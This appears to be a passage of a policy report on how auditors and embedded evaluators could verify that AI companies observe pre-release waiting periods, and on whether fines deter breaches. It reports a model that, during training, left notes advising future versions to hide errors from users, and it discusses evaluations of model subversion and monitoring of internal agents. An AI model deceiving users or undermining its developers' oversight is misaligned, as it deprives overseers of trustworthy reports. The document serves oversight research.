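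| Workload approval | A verifier approved each job before it ran | Design; two to five years away by a 2025 estimate |

Most of this research assumes that a government may be trying to hide a violation from a rival. An American company would find it harder to hide a violation of American law, because it couldn't count on an intelligence agency to help it tamper with chips, and a court could order it to hand over its records. These tools might therefore be secure enough for a domestic waiting period long before they are secure enough for a treaty.

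A developer could also use existing tools to reduce the number of machines the auditor has to watch closely. It could encrypt each new checkpoint and split the key with the auditor, so that for 14 days only approved test machines could load the weights. If it used 500 machines for testing, the auditor would have to watch those 500 closely instead of every chip in the company. The auditor would still have to establish that nobody copied the weights from the training machines before they were encrypted.

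## What do auditors working inside the company add?

An auditor who works inside an AI company and has a login can search its records directly, rather than wait for the company to choose what to hand over. This makes it harder for the company to hide early use of a model or a copy of its weights on an undeclared machine. How much harder depends on the terms of access, which differed widely by early December 2026. Anthropic had given one outside team nearly the same access as its own staff, while OpenAI had promised to do the same but agreed to less.

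### From the pledges to the agreements

In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment on 12 September. He promised outsiders "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

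Negotiations over the details were harder. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR.

Under that agreement, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues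 who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

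Other companies have made broader promises. In September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted in support of embedding evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent evaluation. A company could keep that commitment without giving an evaluator anything like an employee's access.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares their tasks with those of the evaluators at Anthropic.

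| Evaluator and host | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
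| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed published terms for such work. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example in which OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

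The team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo Research had proposed almost the same list six weeks earlier in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It described the items as claims that every developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely.

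For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased, along with the relevant training data and test results. Apollo will also see records of interventions during training, the monitoring systems, and the behaviour they flagged. It can question researchers who know the background and will get tools and computing power for its own tests. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

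OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence for the conclusions. It can't do either merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge.

The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

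Mowshowitz, in thezvi, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI restricts whom they talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

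Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports part of this criticism, describing Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than METR proposed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

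OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The pilot could therefore grow into what Altman promised. Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027, and Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will treat the current phase as transitional.

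### Checking a 14-day wait from inside

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and is not allowed to use it for research on future models until 15 March. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could examine the original records from those two weeks.

An auditor inside the company could start with access permissions, which determine who can load the model. If 60 people have permission and only 45 are testing the model, the auditor can ask why the other 15 need it. The history of permission changes would also show whether someone had access for one afternoon between inspections.

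Permissions don't show who used the model, so the evaluator would check the job logs. Suppose 5,000 jobs loaded the weights during the wait and 4,900 of them came from the testing team's queue. The evaluator could examine all of the remaining 100 and a sample of the 4,900. Someone who works inside the company can also compare the machines in the log with the data-centre team's list and find any machines missing from the log.

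Each job in the log belongs to a user account, but some accounts belong to automated systems, and several engineers may be able to start jobs through the same account. If 30 people who build new models can also use an account named "safety-tests", the name is weak evidence that its jobs were safety tests. The evaluator would need to see who can use each account and which teams they work for.

A job's purpose is the hardest thing to establish, but Anthropic's exemption for safety work depends on it. The evaluator can read the request that started the job, read the code it ran and trace where the results went. If the log labels a job "safety" but the engineer told a colleague in an internal message that it would speed up the next training run, the evaluator has reason to investigate.

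This kind of access could make a clean result much more convincing. In the earlier example, a clean log from the developer raised an auditor's confidence only from 80 to 85 percent, because a violator could produce one 70 percent of the time. If searching the original records cut that rate to 30 percent, a clean result would raise the auditor's confidence from 80 to 93 percent.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to allowing such a check. OpenAI's pilot covers much less of it.

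| Evidence | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Probably, if Anthropic's risk teams can see them | Not among the materials OpenAI lists |
| Job logs | Probably, on the same condition | In part, through training and monitoring records for selected models |
| User accounts | Probably, on the same condition | Not among the materials OpenAI lists |
| Purpose of a job | Documents and conversations with staff | Some documents; approved staff only; no Slack |

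METR could publish what it found about Anthropic's wait, because the agreement covers the company's practices. But it may not spend time on the wait, since it also has to assess the models.

Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, resembles a claim that nobody used a model for 14 days. An evaluator needs complete records to confirm either one, because both are claims that something never happened. Apollo will presumably need dated records of internal use, which could also show when staff first used a model. But its access covers only specific models and periods, so the assessment would not cover early use of any other model.

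A short project may also miss part of a wait. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so it could cover a full 14-day wait only if the wait began in the first four weeks. Evaluators who arrived after the wait could still read old logs, but they could not make unannounced checks during it or question staff while memories were fresh.

### Assessing practices as well as models

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to assess how companies control the models they use internally, and examined the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside the company's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

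Auditors can't answer many of the questions in such an assessment by testing the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover every use of its models, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The same model could be fairly safe at a company that monitors all its agents and dangerous at one that monitors half of them.

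METR gathered some of its information through a questionnaire. OpenAI updated its answers to key questions in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. A questionnaire can cover four companies at once, but each company writes its own answers. If a company says it monitors every internal use of a model, an embedded evaluator could check this by picking 50 jobs from the scheduler and looking for each one in the monitoring records.

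Auditors working inside the company can also produce findings that would otherwise stay private. METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up relied on internal evidence. Outsiders relying on public benchmark scores might not have seen the speedup until Anthropic released the models.

### What evaluators want from companies

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Transluce, set five conditions:

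- The evaluator controls its own reports. The company doesn't own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they can publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
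- The company can't retaliate over unwelcome findings, for example through lawsuits, and the evaluator's funding is secure even if the findings are unflattering.
- Access matches that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilot meets the second condition at least in part, because it brings in four organisations with different skills. The independent board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", a much broader category than the critical interests in the letter. The pilot clearly fails the fifth condition, because OpenAI approves which staff evaluators can question.

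Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations, which benefit when companies give outside evaluators access. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and the signatories also want broader access for researchers who are not embedded in companies.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and let the evaluator try to verify or disprove each one in a public report. This would suit a waiting period, because "no employee used this model for research before 15 March" is a precise claim that a single job record could disprove. The paper also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's pilot has already raised doubts about access. To give evaluators more influence on decisions, the agreements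 could require a company to keep a model out of use while the evaluator investigates a suspected breach.

### Why companies keep some things secret

Companies have good reasons for some of the limits. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training methods and computing power, would help competitors. Embedded evaluators are a compromise because they can examine the secret evidence and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

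But evaluators can also leak confidential information. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn things at one company that would be valuable to the other. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the precautions at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. Both worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI redacted.

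Checking a waiting period requires less confidential information than assessing a training run. Readers need to know when training ended, when research use began and how many exemptions the company granted, none of which would help a rival copy the model. An agreement could list these facts in advance and bar the company from redacting them. Without such an agreement, an evaluator that found a breach could tell the board's committee but might have to keep it from the public. Transluce's terms, for example, bar it from publishing results about internal-only models, which include every model in a pre-release waiting period.

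The rule on conversations could cause a similar problem. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that her team used a new model on day 6. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish this only if OpenAI attested to it or the evaluator found other proof, such as a job record. An evaluator without access to the job logs would depend on the company to confirm its own breach. The rule does help guard against employees misremembering or misunderstanding what they saw, but access to the logs would solve that problem as well.

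Evaluators need some secrecy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer learns its contents in advance. Similarly, if an evaluator uses a company laptop to search the logs during an inspection, and the company can see each search, anyone hiding a breach can learn which machines to avoid.

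### Independence after the evaluator moves in

An embedded evaluator depends on the company for workspace, system access and often an invitation to return. Companies also choose their evaluators, and in Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power. Even unpaid evaluators have something to lose, because they can't do this work without access.

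Companies had even more control over earlier evaluations. METR (2026) disclosed that its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings improves on that arrangement.

Dependence can also affect the employees evaluators need to question. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration. He argues that the firings, justified or not, may discourage others from talking. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not simply "hired to do a specific job".

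The company's list of approved interviewees makes this worse. If ten employees knew about a breach and the company left all ten off the list, auditors would not speak to any of them, no matter how many approved interviews they held.

Even full access has limited use if the team is too small to read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

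Six evaluators have 60 working days between them during a 14-day wait. Suppose they spend half of that time on the exemption for safety work, and each can trace 20 jobs a day from request to result. They would cover 600 jobs. If the safety teams ran 6,000 jobs and one was other research disguised as safety work, the evaluators would have a 10 percent chance of picking it. If 20 were disguised, they would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one, though they would still have to recognise it. A small team can therefore deter routine abuse, but it will probably miss a rare violation unless a tip or an odd record leads it to the right job.

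Evaluators may also grow too close to the people they assess and work beside every day. Those people may have come to see small departures from the rules as normal, as the NASA engineers in Vaughan's study did. If borderline projects used the safety exemption without harm during three waits, an evaluator might stop questioning such projects during the fourth.

Some evaluators might also hope to work for their host or sell it something. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an offer of that size would test any evaluator's independence. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Apollo Research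 excludes employees from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review.

Rotating auditors would limit how close they grow to the company's staff, but the team would lose some knowledge of the company's systems. An evaluator with a team of six could replace two people every two months. Each person would stay for six months, and at any time four of the six would have been there for at least two months, long enough to know where the records are.

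## Do penalties and auditor pay make compliance worthwhile?

Finding a breach does little good if the company earned more from it than it has to pay. California's fines are far too small to outweigh the gain from an early release. The European Union's may be large enough, depending on which year's revenue the calculation uses. Auditors respond to money too. An experiment in India measured how much auditors' reports changed when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

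### When breaking a rule pays

According to the basic theory of inspection, a developer that weighs only money will comply when:

detection probability × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The detection probability is the chance that somebody discovers the breach, proves it and makes the company pay. If auditors notice half of all breaches and regulators win half of the resulting cases, it is 25 percent. The penalty is what the company actually pays, which may be much less than the legal maximum. The gain is the extra profit from breaking the rule. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the detection probability needed to deter a breach. If the gain is larger than the penalty, this probability is above 100 percent, so no amount of auditing can deter the breach.

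The condition leaves out several things that restrain companies. Customers may leave a company that lied about safety, and people harmed by a model may sue for far more than any fine. Engineers may refuse to take part in a breach, or resign over it. Executives may believe that waiting is right, as Anthropic's did when they adopted a 14-day wait that no law required. That belief can restrain a company even when nobody is watching, but executives who think the world is safer with their company in the lead may be more willing to break the rule.

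To put numbers into the condition, suppose a new model would add 5 percent to Anthropic's revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts the company's annual rate at the end of July at more than $65 billion. Five percent of $65 billion is $3.25 billion a year, or about $8.9 million a day, so releasing the model 14 days early would gain about $125 million.

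This figure is rough. A run rate extends revenue from a short recent period, often a single month, to a whole year, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* explains. The figure also leaves out costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs equalled 55 percent of its revenue, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. If costs take the same share of the extra sales, the gain falls to $56 million. But CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that many of the company's computing contracts require payment regardless of use, so the extra sales might add much less cost. Customers who switch from a rival during those two weeks may also stay for years.

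California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which the company would earn from the new model in less than three hours. Even if the state caught every breach, the company would keep $124 million of the $125 million gain. The attorney general might count each of the 14 days as a separate violation, but that would raise the total to only $14 million. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while drafting the law, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and the original figure would have covered 8 percent of the gain.

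The European Union's maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, which would deter the early release if the chance of detection exceeded 6.4 percent. However, the European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the current text of the AI Act, specifies turnover "in the preceding financial year". Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.585 billion, so the maximum would be about $138 million and the chance of detection would have to exceed 91 percent.

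The detection probability needed to deter an early release should fall sharply in 2027, when the maximum fine will be based on 2026 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If it earned at the $65 billion annual rate throughout the second half, its revenue for the year would be $48.8 billion and the maximum fine about $1.46 billion. The table shows the threshold for a release 14 days early.

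| Revenue the model adds | Gain | SB 53, one violation | EU maximum, 2025 revenue | EU maximum, estimated 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $25 million | Cannot deter | 18% | 1.7% |
| 5 percent | $125 million | Cannot deter | 91% | 8.5% |
| 20 percent | $499 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 34% |

A fine based on last year's turnover is weakest against a fast-growing company, because the gain from breaking the rule depends on this year's sales. Longer waits also need better detection. Skipping a 90-day wait before release would be worth about $800 million, which would raise the required chance of detection from the 8.5 percent in the table to 55 percent.

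These calculations assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, but Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and to keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the estimated 2027 maximum, the chance of detecting a 14-day breach would have to be 85 percent to make compliance worthwhile.

### Which conduct the fines cover

A fine can deter early use only if the law treats early use as a violation. SB 53's penalty provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four violations by large developers: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

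If a company announced a 14-day wait only in a blog post, skipping the wait would not violate the framework. Claiming afterwards to have waited might count as a false statement, but according to the Assembly analysis, legislators exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption might cover a manager who relied on an incomplete usage log.

The European fine covers a wider range of conduct, including negligence. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the relevant parts of the AI Act, ignoring measures it requests, refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate, or answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The last of these is especially useful for checking a wait. If a company left 200 machines out of a log the Commission had requested, the Commission could fine it for the omission without proving what those machines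 had run.

The Act may not cover models used only inside the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that a new model helping its researchers on day 5 was not yet covered. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the penalty for breaking a framework's rule on internal use is still at most $1 million per violation.

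The gain from early internal use is also hard to value in dollars, because no customer pays for it. The company benefits when its next model arrives sooner or works better, but use of the new model is only one of many causes. Suppose 14 days of early use brings the next model forward by one day, and that model also adds 5 percent to revenue. The gain is then $8.9 million, nearly nine times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. If early use saves three days, the gain is $27 million.

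Nobody can yet measure those days reliably, so a regulator would struggle to set a fine that matched them. Executives may also value them at far more than one would estimate from current sales. If they believe that the first company to automate AI research will dominate the industry, they may treat a fine of 3 percent of turnover as an ordinary business expense.

### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

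Detection depends partly on auditors reporting what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

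The system already let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

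The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
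- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges make unannounced repeat checks at some plants under the old system. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but the repeat checks found only 19 percent there. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the repeat checks found 59 percent.

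This bunching suggests that auditors invented readings that would pass without attracting attention. If plants had been keeping their pollution just within the limit, the repeat checks would have bunched there too. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system still placed 39 percent of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

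A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11.

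The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction in pollution, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties help explain this. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. More honest audits made violations easier to detect at every plant, but mainly the plants that risked severe penalties cleaned up. An AI developer facing honest auditors and a $1 million fine would be in much the same position as a plant slightly over the limit.

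The experiment tested the four changes together, so it did not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose abruptly when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depended on each other. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if there had been no repeat checks, and they would still have had reason to build a reputation for leniency if they had not been assigned by an outside party.

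### Five developers and few auditors

Many plans for auditing AI companies resemble Gujarat's old system. OpenAI's blueprint would have each large developer hire its own auditor every year, and the White House has told developers to hire their own. The Institute for Security and Technology points out the conflict of interest in OpenAI's plan and mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies.

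Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest of Gujarat's changes to copy. A regulator could charge each covered developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. The payment would have to cover the real cost of the work, which can be high, as it was in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor on a small flat fee would have the same reason to skip checks as the auditors in Gujarat. Unpaid work, such as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, avoids payment by the company but needs another source of funding.

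Random assignment is harder with so few organisations. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and says a pool of qualified auditors does not yet meaningfully exist. If four organisations could do the work and two had a conflict of interest with a developer, the draw would be between the other two. The developer still couldn't pick the more lenient one or dismiss its auditor after a bad report.

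AI auditors also need time to learn a company's systems, so an agency could assign them for two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client. They add that auditors with few competitors may care more about their reputations, but that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

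Repeat checks would work well against careless or dishonest auditors. In the earlier example, six evaluators traced 600 jobs from a 14-day wait. A second team could retrace a random 120 of them. If the first team had wrongly cleared 30 jobs, the second team's sample would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the first team had wrongly cleared only three, the chance would be about 49 percent.

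The second team should have no prospect of taking over the first team's contract. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the repeat checks belonged to a class of auditors that could not audit the plants in the experiment. Because there are so few AI evaluators, a government agency might have to do the repeat checks.

Unlike a factory's smoke, which an engineer can return to measure two weeks later, a wait can't be observed after it has ended. A second team working from the company's records would also miss any machines the company had left out of them. Unannounced checks during the wait would be more useful, because inspectors could see which machines were running.

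An accuracy bonus would be difficult because it too requires a reliable measure of the truth. Paying auditors for each breach they reported would encourage false accusations. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could arrange with a few company employees to plant ten imitation violations among the job records and base the auditor's bonus on how many the auditor found. This would reward careful searching, but only of the records the auditor could see.

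Government assessors could replace private ones. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that private auditors are most useful when there are too many companies for officials to inspect. It thinks government assessment of about five developers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. There is some reason for caution, because the High Court in Gujarat introduced private audits after official inspections there seemed to have failed. An American agency would also have to recruit people from the companies it inspected, and would struggle to match what those companies pay.

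### Remedies other than fines

A regulator could punish a developer for skipping a required wait by imposing a longer one on its next model. Suppose a developer skips a 14-day wait, and it loses as much from each day its next model is delayed as it gained from each day it skipped. To deter the breach, the extra delay has to be longer than 14 days divided by the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Extra delay needed to deter the breach |
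|---|---|
| 80% | More than 17.5 days |
| 50% | More than 28 days |
| 25% | More than 56 days |
| 10% | More than 140 days |

This penalty grows with the company's sales, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate its revenue. It would also suit breaches inside the company, where the gain is mostly time. But many courts would consider a 140-day delay excessive for a 14-day breach, and the delay could hold back a model safer than the one already in use. Harsh penalties also give companies more reason to hide mistakes. The regulator could halve the delay for a company that reported its own breach, but a company that weighed only the delay would report only if it thought it was more than 50 percent likely to be caught.

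Blocking a release is more direct. Anthropic's June framework would also let the government reverse a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A block before release keeps customers from using an unsafe model and removes the income from releasing it early. Reversing a release is harder because businesses may already depend on the model. Neither measure takes back what researchers gained by using a model early inside the company, so the regulator would have to respond to early internal use by delaying the next model.

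Publishing an auditor's findings is much cheaper than going to court, and it can hurt a company whose customers or investors care about safety, but only if the report names the company. ZwillGen notes that California's annual reports on safety incidents, which start in 2027, will contain anonymised and combined information, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not who was responsible. A useful finding about a shortened waiting period would name the developer, the rule and the number of days cut.

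Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of detection without changing the penalty. Suppose ten employees know that their team used a model early, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40 percent. If better protection doubled each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 65 percent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a loyal or frightened team might stay silent.

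Even if every report led to a fine, a 65 percent chance of paying $1 million has an expected cost of $650,000, far below the $125 million gain from an early release. The same chance of paying Europe's estimated maximum fine for 2027 has an expected cost of about $950 million.

SB 53 protects California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Kodama and Chen add that a separate state law protects all California-based employees who report violations. Staff whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026 and can write to the AI Office through an online tool.

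California's protection has gaps. The Assembly analysis records that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, so a contractor who maintained the usage logs would have less protection than an employee doing the same work. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that whistleblowers who sue under the act can obtain only court orders and attorneys' fees, so an engineer who lost her job for reporting early use could not recover damages under it.
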